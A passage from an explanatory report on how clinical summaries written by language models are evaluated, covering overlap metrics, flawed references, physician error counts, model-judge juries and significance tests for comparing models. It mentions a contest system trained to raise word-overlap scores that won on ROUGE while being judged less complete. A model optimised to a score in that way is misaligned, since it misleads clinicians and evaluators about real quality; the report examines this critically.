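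In Reiter's review, correlations were mostly medium or high only for machine translation at the system level. For programs that generate other text, agreement was poor at both the system and text levels. Of the six correlations for other kinds of language system, five were low and one, from a study of automatic summarisation, was high.

Even in translation, agreement between BLEU and human rankings varied a great deal. At the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares systems every year, the correlations ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013 for English to German, and from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German to English. Although the languages and the type of text were the same every year, a high correlation in one year was a poor guide to the next. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people did a task using the texts, and those correlations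 were all low or negative.

Some of the early correlations were probably low because several strong systems used hand-written rules. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) note in *Tangled up in BLEU* that such systems tended to get low BLEU scores despite their quality. The correlations rose once most entries used similar technology. Clinical comparisons often mix models trained on a hospital's own summaries with general models that were not trained on them, the kind of mixture that probably lowered the early correlations in translation.

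Mathur and colleagues also showed that one or two very bad systems can make a metric look better than it is. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line and is very sensitive to extreme values. Among 22 English-to-German systems from 2019, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 without the two worst systems. For English to Kazakh, removing two outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58.

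The most extreme case was another metric, YiSi-2, whose correlation for English to German fell from 0.92 to −0.01. It had given a terrible system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to people's ratings. Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation. For Gujarati to English, BLEU had scored a bad system too high, and removing that system raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

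The correlation between a metric and human judgments is very unstable when it is calculated on a small group of similar systems. For German-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. Mathur and colleagues attribute such swings to the small number of systems and their similar quality, and they doubt that the data show metrics getting worse as systems get better. A comparison of a few frontier models has the same two problems.

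Borisov and colleagues had six open models summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients for a radiologist about to describe an abdominal scan. Eighteen radiologists rated the 180 summaries, with three agreeing on each rating. The table gives the averages.

| Model | BLEU | Relevance (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Share with invented information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 3.83 | 3.70 | 0.90 |
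| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.10 | 3.27 | 3.17 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.09 | 3.57 | 3.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.08 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 0.60 |

BLEU and the radiologists' relevance ratings put the six models in almost the same order, with only the two Gemma models swapped. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would agree this well or better, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The correlation between the scores themselves, rather than their ranks, is 0.71.

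Much of the agreement comes from two weak models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Without them, the correlation for relevance is 0.80, which four models would reach by chance one time in six, and the correlation for completeness is zero. Dropping them is a harsh test, because neither would count as an outlier under Mathur and colleagues' rule, which compares a system's distance from the median with the typical distance. Still, BLEU evidently helped separate poor models from decent ones here but did little to identify the best of the decent ones.

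The study also had no reference summaries, so the researchers took the unusual step of computing BLEU against each patient's record, which was 2,000 to 4,600 words long. This makes the brevity penalty very large. A summary that copied a quarter of the record word for word would score 0.05, and one that copied a third would score 0.14. Longer summaries probably also seemed more complete and relevant to the radiologists, so length alone could account for much of the agreement.

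Borisov and colleagues call the automatic metrics "poorly applicable" to their task, partly because one number can't separate different qualities. The last column of the table supports this view. By the paper's definition of the scale, the model with the highest BLEU invented information in 27 of its 30 summaries, more than any other model. That is strange for the model with the highest relevance rating, and the scale may have been reversed by mistake, but either way BLEU doesn't detect invented facts.

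### References as a standard

All of these correlations depend on the references, and a study of emergency handoff notes shows how badly misleading references can be. Ward teams use these notes to learn what happened in the emergency department. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared notes by a fine-tuned Llama 2 with notes written by physicians at a New York hospital. Three emergency physicians rated both notes for each of 50 patients.

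| | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness (1–5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Readability (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's notes scored higher than the physicians' on every automatic measure, but reviewers rated the physicians' notes higher on every criterion. In 13 of the 150 ratings of the model's notes, reviewers gave an omission a 2 for safety, on a scale where 1 means a life-threatening risk, and they gave faulty logic a 2 in another 11. None of the physicians' notes got a rating that low for either problem. Hartman and colleagues concluded that the model's notes were promising but inferior on average, and that clinicians should review and edit each one before using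 it.

The way the references were made explains most of the conflict between the overlap scores and the reviewers' preferences. An informatics specialist and three emergency physicians had spent 200 hours revising the hospital's handoff notes. The team trained the model on 1,500 cases from this revised set and took the references from the remaining 100. The model had therefore learned the style of the references, while the physicians on duty had written in their own. The three physicians who had helped revise the references also reviewed the notes, and they still preferred the ones that resembled the references less.

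Comparing the notes with the patient's record instead of a reference didn't help. SCALE, a metric that checks whether the record supports each statement, also scored the model's notes higher than the physicians', by 0.691 to 0.456. The researchers point out that automatic metrics penalise physicians for using shorthand and for adding knowledge that is not in the source notes.

Developers can also train a model to score well on a metric. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) describes a summarisation contest in which the team ixa-sum came first in most languages. The team trained its system with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a chosen score. The scores used for such training in the contest included word overlap. For English case reports, ixa-sum beat the second-placed team on ROUGE-1 (0.44 to 0.38) and on BERTScore (0.88 to 0.87).

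A language model used as a judge rated ixa-sum's English summaries less complete, at 0.83 to 0.94. This is weaker evidence than clinicians' ratings would be, since the judge was a small model with 9 billion parameters. The pattern also varied by language, and in Catalan ixa-sum led on both overlap and completeness. The overlap metrics disagreed with each other in Russian, where one of the top two teams led on BERTScore and the other on ROUGE-1.

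Some references contain information that no model could have found in its input, as Bedi and colleagues saw in MedHELM's radiology summaries. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2025) reports text lengths for a training set from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The notes from a hospital stay totalled 1,553 words on average, while the discharge summary averaged 1,803. A summary longer than its sources very likely includes facts from elsewhere. Rodrigues and Lopes had excluded stays with too many notes for their smaller models, which may exaggerate the problem, but they also suggest that summaries may contain information "not present anywhere else".

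Some of the radiologists' summaries in Van Veen and colleagues' study referred to earlier scans that GPT-4 had never received, so the researchers told the physician readers to disregard those phrases. BLEU and ROUGE scores still drop when the model leaves them out.

Reference summaries can also be worse than the model's. In Van Veen and colleagues' study, physicians preferred the human summary in 19% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 36%, and rated the rest as equal. For the radiology reports, readers never rated the human summary as more correct. One human problem list included a urinary tract infection that the patient didn't have. Once a model writes about as well as the people who wrote the references, a higher overlap score may only mean that it writes more like them.

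Competent doctors also write impressions in different styles. In another part of the PET study, three physicians rated the overall usefulness of impressions on a five-point scale. They gave their own impressions an average of 4.75, and rated their colleagues' impressions (4.03) about the same as those PEGASUS wrote in their style (4.08). One doctor's impression is therefore an incomplete standard for judging a model, and the model's overlap score depends on which doctor wrote the reference.

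Metrics that need no reference would avoid these problems if they worked. Rodrigues and Lopes used one called BLANC, which measures how much a summary helps a language model understand the source, and said it correlates with human judgement. In the PET study, its correlation with the physician's ratings was 0.17. Two other reference-free metrics, SUPERT and SummaQA, each had a correlation of 0.08, so even BLEU was a better guide for these reports.

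### BRIDGE's scores for generated text

In BRIDGE, models score around 20 on question answering and summarisation. Wu and colleagues write this as "around 20%" and take it as a sign that models face significant challenges in generating clinical text. The main metric for these tasks is the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 doesn't mean that 20% of the answers, or of the facts in them, are right.

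With F1 used for each part, the false report of a clot would score 92 on this scale against its reference. The correct reports "no evidence of pe on ct" and "ct negative for pe" would score 69 and 12.

Interpreting a score of 20 requires knowing what a good clinician would score, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the suite still needs a human baseline. The handoff study allows a rough estimate. Its physicians' notes had a ROUGE-1 of 0.251, and averaging this with their ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L gives about 16 on BRIDGE's scale. Reviewers rated those notes 4.36 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.90 for correctness. The model's notes would score about 40, although the reviewers liked them less.

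The two studies use different texts and references, so the score of 16 isn't a human baseline for BRIDGE. It does show that good work can score below 20. The models may well have written poor summaries for BRIDGE, but ROUGE alone can't establish that.

Wu and colleagues chose ROUGE over BLEU and BERTScore because all three showed similar trends and ROUGE separated the models more clearly. Clearer separation doesn't make the ranking more accurate. All three metrics use the same references, so a fault in the references would affect all of them. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is accurate.

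Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model that Google released in 2024, had the highest zero-shot score for summarisation, 34.7. The other 94 models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall score. Gemma may have written the best summaries, or its summaries may have been about the right length and worded like the references, which would raise its ROUGE score without making the summaries more useful to a doctor.

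The radiologists in Borisov and colleagues' study rated the same Gemma model, although on different texts and in Russian. They ranked it second of six for completeness, behind the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, and third for relevance. Llama 3.3 70B scored below Gemma on BRIDGE's summaries, but the radiologists rated it higher for relevance, structure and leaving out unneeded material.

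## Clinician review, error counts and model judges

A clinical summary can overlap with its reference and still be wrong, so a person or another model has to read it. Clinicians can rate the whole summary, reviewers can check each statement and count the errors, or a language model can grade it. All three methods require more resources than BLEU, and their results are easy to misread.

### Ratings by clinicians

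McKinney and colleagues call human review the gold standard, but note that it is hard to do at scale and that reviewers may disagree. They see an advantage in published instruments such as QUEST, which sets out the qualities to rate. Nobody can pool the results when each team uses its own criteria.

Average ratings can make two sets of summaries look more alike than they are. In Hartman and colleagues' study of emergency handoff notes, the physicians' notes averaged less than half a point higher than the model's for correctness. But the physicians' notes got less than full marks for correctness in 14 of 150 ratings, and the model's notes in 52.

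A rating also doesn't identify the mistake. A 3 for correctness could mean one wrong dose or several trivial errors, and a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which.

### Splitting a summary into statements

A reviewer counts errors by splitting the summary into statements and looking for each one in the source. For example, a model might summarise the discharge note of the man with COPD as "71-year-old man with COPD, admitted with chest pain, improved with bronchodilators and steroids".

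| Statement in the summary | What the note contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 71-year-old man | The same | Supported |
| Has COPD | The same | Supported |
| Came in with chest pain | Shortness of breath | Wrong |
| Improved with bronchodilators | The same | Supported |
| Improved with steroids | Nothing about steroids | Invented |
| – | Hypertension | Missing |

A reviewer can find wrong and invented facts by going through the summary. To find missing facts, the reviewer has to go through the source and decide what belonged in the summary. This is more a matter of opinion, because a good summary leaves out most of the source.

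The error rate depends on the unit counted. Two of the summary's five statements are wrong or invented, an error rate of 40%. The summary is a single sentence, so the rate per sentence is 100%.

### Two studies of GPT-4

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors sentence by sentence. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations, in which GPT-4 wrote notes from the transcripts. Nearly all the consultations were mock visits to a family doctor. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

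Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had content that the transcript didn't support. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the doctors marked 1,712 (3.45%) as relevant but missing from the note. The omission rate is low partly because the total includes everything anyone said, much of which doesn't belong in a note. Each note averaged 0.42 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted errors by summary. They had two models summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Two emergency medicine residents checked ten parts of each summary, such as the history, examination and plan, for three kinds of error: inaccuracies, which contradict the note; hallucinations, which are invented facts whose correct values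 aren't in the note; and omissions of relevant information.

| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |

Different units account for most of the nearly 30-fold difference between GPT-4's hallucination rates of 1.47% in Asgari and colleagues' study and 42% in Williams and colleagues' San Francisco study. Asgari and colleagues also count a sentence that negates a fact in the transcript as a hallucination, whereas Williams and colleagues would class it as an inaccuracy. Adding hallucinations and inaccuracies gives 58 errors in the 100 San Francisco emergency summaries, or 0.58 per summary, compared with 0.42 in Asgari and colleagues' study.

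In 15 of those 58 cases, the model had filled in text that the hospital had removed to protect the patient's identity. Complete records would have no such gaps, and without these cases the figure is 0.43 per summary, almost the same as in the other study. Both teams used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so similar rates are plausible, though such a close match is partly luck. Of Asgari and colleagues' 191 sentences, 54 came from one failed experiment in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts. Their total also includes a set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison.

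Initial agreement between the San Francisco reviewers was 95.8% for inaccuracies, 93.6% for hallucinations and 91.9% for omissions. These figures are less impressive if they refer to the ten parts of each summary rather than to whole summaries, because most parts had no errors. Two reviewers who each flagged one part in twenty at random would still agree on about 90% of the parts.

Error counts help developers improve a system because they show what went wrong. Asgari and colleagues revised their prompts between experiments, and in one series the omissions that could affect a patient's care fell from 61 to none. The reported 75% reduction in serious hallucinations is less certain because it was a drop from four to one. The team also compared prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the best prompts may work less well on other consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose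 product used the first prompts in the series.

They conclude that their best setups made fewer errors than clinicians do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. For this comparison, they count only the serious errors. If minor ones are included, one of their two best setups made 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is much closer to the four in human-written notes. In their own test, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

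### Grading the harm

Both teams graded severity, because an invented diagnosis is more serious than an invented reminder to come back if symptoms get worse. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found that 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions were major, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

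The study also used a method from the safety assessment of medical devices, which combines how likely an error is with how much harm it could do. Harm ranges from minor, such as a slight injury to one patient, to catastrophic, such as several deaths. Likelihood ranges from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). A test of 25 notes is too small to put any error it finds in the lowest category, because one case in 25 is 4%.

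Williams and colleagues had one emergency physician score the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57 overall, 0.42 for hallucinations, 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. The two studies therefore differ on which kind of error is worse, probably because many of the hallucinations in the San Francisco study were routine advice about follow-up.

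A low average can also hide a dangerous error. In one summary, GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", for a patient who had a migraine. The physician scored this error 6. Two omissions scored 4, for potential permanent harm. One of them was that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol.

### Rates for other models

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, and few published error counts cover newer models. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for open models that summarised reports of clot removal after a stroke. The most common mistake was naming the wrong side of the body, which accounted for 45% of the hallucinations. This one-word error hardly changes overlap scores.

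*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches the share of sentences that Asgari and colleagues found to be unsupported. Their notes averaged 0.42 unsupported sentences each, so up to 42% of the notes could have contained at least one, and counting notes instead of sentences could have given a much higher rate from the same data. The checklist also cites a review of 30 medical summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. None of these hallucination rates is a good guide to how often a frontier model of late 2026 makes mistakes.

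Software can do part of the checking. McKinney and colleagues describe two tools, ACUEval and VeriFact, that use a language model to split a text into facts and compare each with the source. VeriFact does this for documents such as the hospital course in a discharge summary. The method is well suited to finding wrong and invented content, but a tool that starts from the summary's statements can't find what the summary leaves out. In both GPT-4 studies, omissions were at least as common as inventions.

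### MedHELM's jury

A model judge receives the task, the output and a list of criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score. MedHELM's jury has three judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each rates the output from 1 to 5 for accuracy (which includes adherence to medical guidelines), completeness and clarity, and the final score is the mean of the nine ratings. The judges get the same prompts for a given benchmark. They score without first writing out their reasoning, which keeps the cost down.

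The jury costs far less than human review. The 13 benchmarks that go to the jury contain 6,578 items. At the £5 per note that Asgari and colleagues paid their doctors, two readings of every item would cost about £66,000 for each model tested. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* puts the jury's cost at no more than $766 to $960 per model. For a cheap model, judging the answers still costs much more than generating them. GPT-4o mini's answers to the whole suite cost $39 to generate and about 20 times as much to judge.

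The jury uses the reference only when necessary, which is an advantage when references are poor, as some are for the radiology summaries. Its average scores for those summaries were about the same whether or not a filter had flagged the reference as faulty.

Averaging the criteria can also hide poor accuracy. A summary rated 2 for accuracy and 5 for both completeness and clarity gets 4.0, the same as one rated 4 on everything, though few doctors would consider them equally good. The judges' average ratings for clarity were all between 4.74 and 4.97, so it barely separates the models. Completeness varied the most, so it has a large influence on which output scores higher.

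The judges differ in leniency. Claude gave an average accuracy score of 3.91, Llama gave 4.25 and GPT-4o gave 4.36. This is harmless as long as the same three judges score every model. If one judge were replaced, new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones.

MedHELM reports that the results hardly depend on the choice of judges, based on "all seven possible three-judge combinations". Four judges give four such combinations and five give ten, so no pool gives exactly seven. Seven is, however, the number of ways to pick one, two or three judges from three. The test therefore probably compared subsets of the same jury, in which case it doesn't show that three different models would produce a similar ranking. Even among these combinations, the average rank correlation was only 0.54 for NoteExtract, though it was above 0.8 for the other 12 benchmarks.

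### Does the jury match clinicians?

To validate the jury, the team had 20 clinicians rate 56 outputs on the same three criteria. Of these, 31 were clinical notes written from conversations between doctors and patients (the ACI-Bench benchmark), and 25 were answers to patients' questions (MEDIQA). The team measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares how much the outputs differ from each other with how much the raters disagree about them:

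ICC = (MS_cases − MS_error) / MS_cases

MS_cases measures how much the outputs' average scores vary, and MS_error measures the variation that remains after removing differences between outputs and between raters. The ICC is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and about 0 if their scores are unrelated.

Before calculating the ICC, the team rescaled each rater's scores to the same mean and spread. Scoring every output one point too high therefore doesn't lower a judge's ICC, which here measures whether the raters score the same outputs highly, not whether they give the same marks. For two raters with equal spread, MS_cases is 1 + r and MS_error is 1 − r, where r is the ordinary correlation between their scores. The formula then reduces to 2r / (1 + r), which is higher than r when r is between 0 and 1.

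| Agreement with clinicians | ICC, all 56 outputs (95% interval) | Approximate correlation | ICC, clinical notes | ICC, patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.69) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05 to 0.67) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0 to 0.63) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Other clinicians, in pairs | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

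At a correlation of 0.31, the jury would agree with the clinicians on the better of two random outputs about 60% of the time, compared with about 59% for BERTScore. With 56 outputs, the intervals overlap almost completely, though the paper describes the jury as "notably" better than the automatic metrics.

The jury agreed with clinicians less than ROUGE-L did on clinical notes, the task closest to summarisation, and slightly less than BERTScore did on patients' questions. Its overall lead is therefore not consistent across tasks. The subsets for each task are even smaller, though, so they don't show that ROUGE-L is the better measure for notes.

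The paper's discussion also credits the jury with "beating clinician–clinician agreement", because 0.47 is higher than 0.43. But 0.47 measures the jury's agreement with the clinicians' average rating of each output, while 0.43 measures agreement between pairs of individual clinicians. An average is more stable than one person's rating because individual quirks partly cancel out.

This advantage can be estimated. If two clinicians' scores typically have a correlation of 0.27, a third clinician's correlation with the average of the two would be 0.27 / √((1 + 0.27) / 2), or about 0.34, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.51. In a fair comparison, a single clinician would then have a slightly higher ICC than the jury, although a gap of 0.04 in either direction means little with so few outputs.

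The clinicians' figure is shaky because it could include pairs who had rated only two outputs in common, and a correlation over two outputs can only be 1 or −1, barring ties. The jury seems to have agreed with clinicians roughly as well as one clinician agrees with another, which isn't very well. The other 11 benchmarks that use the jury, including the one on brief hospital courses, have no validation against clinicians' ratings.

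### Written rubrics

"Accuracy" and "completeness" are vague, and raters disagree partly because they interpret them differently. A rubric can instead list what a good answer to a particular item must contain. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote the criteria, each worth a positive or negative number of points, and GPT-4.1 marks which ones the reply meets.

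Suppose a patient describes sudden chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining what to do until it arrives, 5 for asking about medicines, and −8 for suggesting that the patient wait until morning. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum of 20. A reply that meets the first two criteria scores 0.75. One that tells the patient to call an ambulance but also suggests waiting scores 0.1, and one that only suggests waiting scores −0.4.

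On such a scale, a short reply that does the most important thing scores 0.5, and each correct addition raises the score. This gives long replies an advantage unless the rubric deducts points for padding. Bedi and colleagues, who were presenting a rival benchmark, criticise HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive and risk-averse answers, but their own completeness criterion may have a similar effect. Rewarding length is a particular drawback for summaries, since a summary that repeats the whole record leaves nothing out.

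A rubric also depends on where its writers practise. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated the HealthBench conversations into Japanese. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.479 in English to 0.446 in Japanese, which the researchers attribute partly to the criteria still being in English. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the material suited Japanese medicine. It rated 82% of the conversations as directly usable, but only 39% of the rubric criteria.

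That second figure probably overstates the problem. The counts in the categories for the criteria add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so the model apparently gave one verdict on each conversation's whole list. It could have marked a list as needing changes because of one unsuitable item, such as an American hotline number. No clinicians checked the verdicts.

MedHELM uses the same criteria for every item in a benchmark. Bedi and colleagues suggest that rubrics for individual items would work better, especially where no good reference exists. They cite 2025 work by Croxford and colleagues on using a model to judge generated clinical text.

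### What 9,217 physician scores show about judges

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test of model judges in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, published in September. They collected 9,217 scores from seven published studies into a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. Eleven physicians had used written rubrics to score answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The answers are about diagnosis and treatment, so the results may not carry over to summaries.

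The team gave the same rubrics to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, three frontier models from early 2026 or earlier. The table shows how often the best of the three agreed with a physician's score and how often physicians agreed with each other.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases (*NEJM* conferences) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Reasoning about teaching cases (*NEJM* Healer) | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
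| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Treatment decisions (Grey Matters) | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best judge matched the physicians on three of the five tasks. But the best model varied by task, and a researcher without physician scores wouldn't know which one to choose. The choice can make a large difference. On the landmark cases, where the rubric has 19 points, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time and the other two only 28% to 30%.

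Physicians also agreed with each other least on those landmark cases, partly because a 19-point scale offers more ways to differ. Percentages from different tasks therefore can't be compared directly.

Buckley and colleagues also found that a high rubric score doesn't prove that the model used the patient's details. They gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case. With 50 tokens or fewer, roughly 40 words, it listed the right diagnosis among its top ten for 42% of the *NEJM* conference cases and ranked it first for 12%. On four of five treatment questions, it reached at least 80% of the maximum score within 50 tokens. They suggest that some rubrics may give credit for good guesses, much as the exam questions in an earlier test could be answered without their images.

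### Biases and remedies

In GRAND-ROUNDS, the model judges' leniency varied from task to task. Claude gave the *NEJM* conference cases an average score of 71%, well below the physicians' 88%, but gave the emergency cases 82%, slightly above their 78%. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three models on the conference cases but 15 points harsher than the physicians on the landmark cases. If a judge's leniency were constant, researchers could easily correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score. When it varies, a correction worked out on one task could make the scores on another less accurate.

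Judges may also favour their own model family. McKinney and colleagues warn that this preference can be strong and recommend a judge from a different family than the models under test. In MedHELM, however, all three jurors are among the nine models ranked. DeepSeek R1 still tied for first with no DeepSeek model on the jury, and Llama came second to last even though it was a juror. These results are evidence against strong favouritism, but a slight preference could still decide the order of two models with close scores. Buckley and colleagues checked four of their tasks for self-preference and found no systematic sign of it.

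Using several model judges is the most common remedy, and it helps if their errors are unrelated. But the group can perform worse than its best member. On the landmark cases, the three frontier models together agreed with physicians 44% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini alone. On the conference cases, they reached 83% together, compared with 87% for GPT-5 alone. Using several judges is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows which one is best, but it doesn't replace checking against clinicians.

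Revising the prompt did not reliably improve agreement. Buckley and colleagues added five physician-scored examples to the prompt of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. This helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on the teaching cases from 76% to 67%. An automatically optimised prompt lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

Training the same model on physician scores worked better. The resulting judge, PrecepTron, needed between 2 and 46 scored cases per task. Agreement rose from 82% to 92% on the conference cases and from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases, where it trained on 93 answers to only two cases. The model is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, so patient data needn't leave the hospital. It also reproduced the main findings of five of the published studies on cases it hadn't trained on.

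A judge trained this way learns the opinions of one group of physicians, including their leniency. Buckley and colleagues describe a case in which PrecepTron gave full marks to a borderline diagnosis, and suspect that it had learned leniency from the physicians whose scores it was trained on. They suggest that researchers could make use of this by training a second judge on scores from specialists or local doctors and checking whether a study's conclusion changes.

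McKinney and colleagues recommend keeping the judge fixed throughout a study, having people review a sample of its verdicts, and using the agreement between the human reviewers as a baseline. For that baseline to be fair, the judge and each human reviewer should be compared with the same target, such as the average of the remaining reviewers.

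## When a small gap between two models means something

When two models are compared, one nearly always scores higher. Suppose model A correctly answers 80% of 1,000 questions about clinical notes, and model B correctly answers 78% of the same questions. B might score higher on another 1,000 questions about similar notes, and sampling statistics give a rough idea of how likely that is.

### How far luck can move a score

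Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set that its builders could have used. A model's true score is its average over that larger set, and its benchmark score is an estimate. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true score. If p is the share of n items that the model gets right,

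SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For A, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If researchers drew many benchmarks from the larger set and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. A's interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5% and B's from 75.4% to 80.6%.

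The gap has a standard error too. If A and B had answered separate sets of questions, the gap's standard error would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.8 points. The interval for the 2-point gap would be 2 ± 3.6 points, or −1.6 to 5.6. That range includes zero, so B could easily be as good as A or better.

For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as a jury's ratings, the variance of the item scores replaces p(1 − p). Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used p(1 − p) for F1 scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

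A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling these questions instead of similar ones. An interval calculated from exam questions does not show how well a model would do on hospital notes.

### Comparing the models item by item

A and B answered the same questions, so a hard question that both missed lowers both scores without changing the gap. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. The same two scores can come from very different numbers of these questions.

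| | 60 disagreements | 200 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 690 |
| Only A right | 40 | 110 |
| Only B right | 20 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 180 | 110 |
| Gap | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| McNemar p-value | 0.01 | 0.16 |

McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the models are equally good, A should win about half of them. With b wins for A and c for B, the test statistic is

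χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For 40 wins against 20, the statistic is 400/60, or 6.7. The p-value, which is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good, is about 0.01. For 110 against 90, the statistic is 400/200, or 2, and p is about 0.16. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so A's lead is significant in the first case but not the second. With a couple of dozen disagreements or fewer, the exact coin-toss probabilities are safer than this formula.

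A reader can't tell from scores of 80% and 78% which case applies. They need the results for each item, or at least the number of disagreements between the two models, but leaderboards often show only averages.

Treating the scores as separate samples amounts to assuming that the models' mistakes are unrelated. In that case A and B would disagree on about 332 questions, A would win 176 to 156, and p would be 0.27. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, so they disagree less often and the paired comparison is more precise. Miller calls this a "free" gain and recommends that researchers publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation r between the models' item scores. With r, the standard error of the gap is

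SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

In the example, r is 0.82 with 60 disagreements and 0.40 with 200. The same method works for jury ratings or any other score averaged over items. The analyst subtracts B's score from A's on each item and calculates the standard error of the mean difference.

### The bootstrap, for BLEU and pooled F1

BLEU for a whole test set pools the n-gram counts from all the summaries instead of averaging per-summary scores, so no simple formula gives its standard error. F1 scores that pool hits and misses across notes have a similar problem.

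The bootstrap gets around this by using the test set as a stand-in for the larger set of possible items. For the 403 patients in Gao and colleagues' test set of heart operations, it would work as follows:

1. Draw 403 patients at random from the test set, returning each one before the next draw. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Calculate each model's BLEU on the drawn patients, pooling the n-gram counts as usual, and record the gap.
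3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Both models must be scored on the same patients in each draw. Drawing separate patients for each model would lose the benefit of pairing. The script also has to draw whole summaries, because the sentences and n-grams within a summary aren't independent.

ROUGE is usually an average of per-summary scores, so the ordinary paired formula works for it. On a large test set, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval, and Miller considers it unnecessary for plain averages. For either metric, a narrow interval shows only that the gap in word overlap is real.

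### The smallest gap that a benchmark can detect

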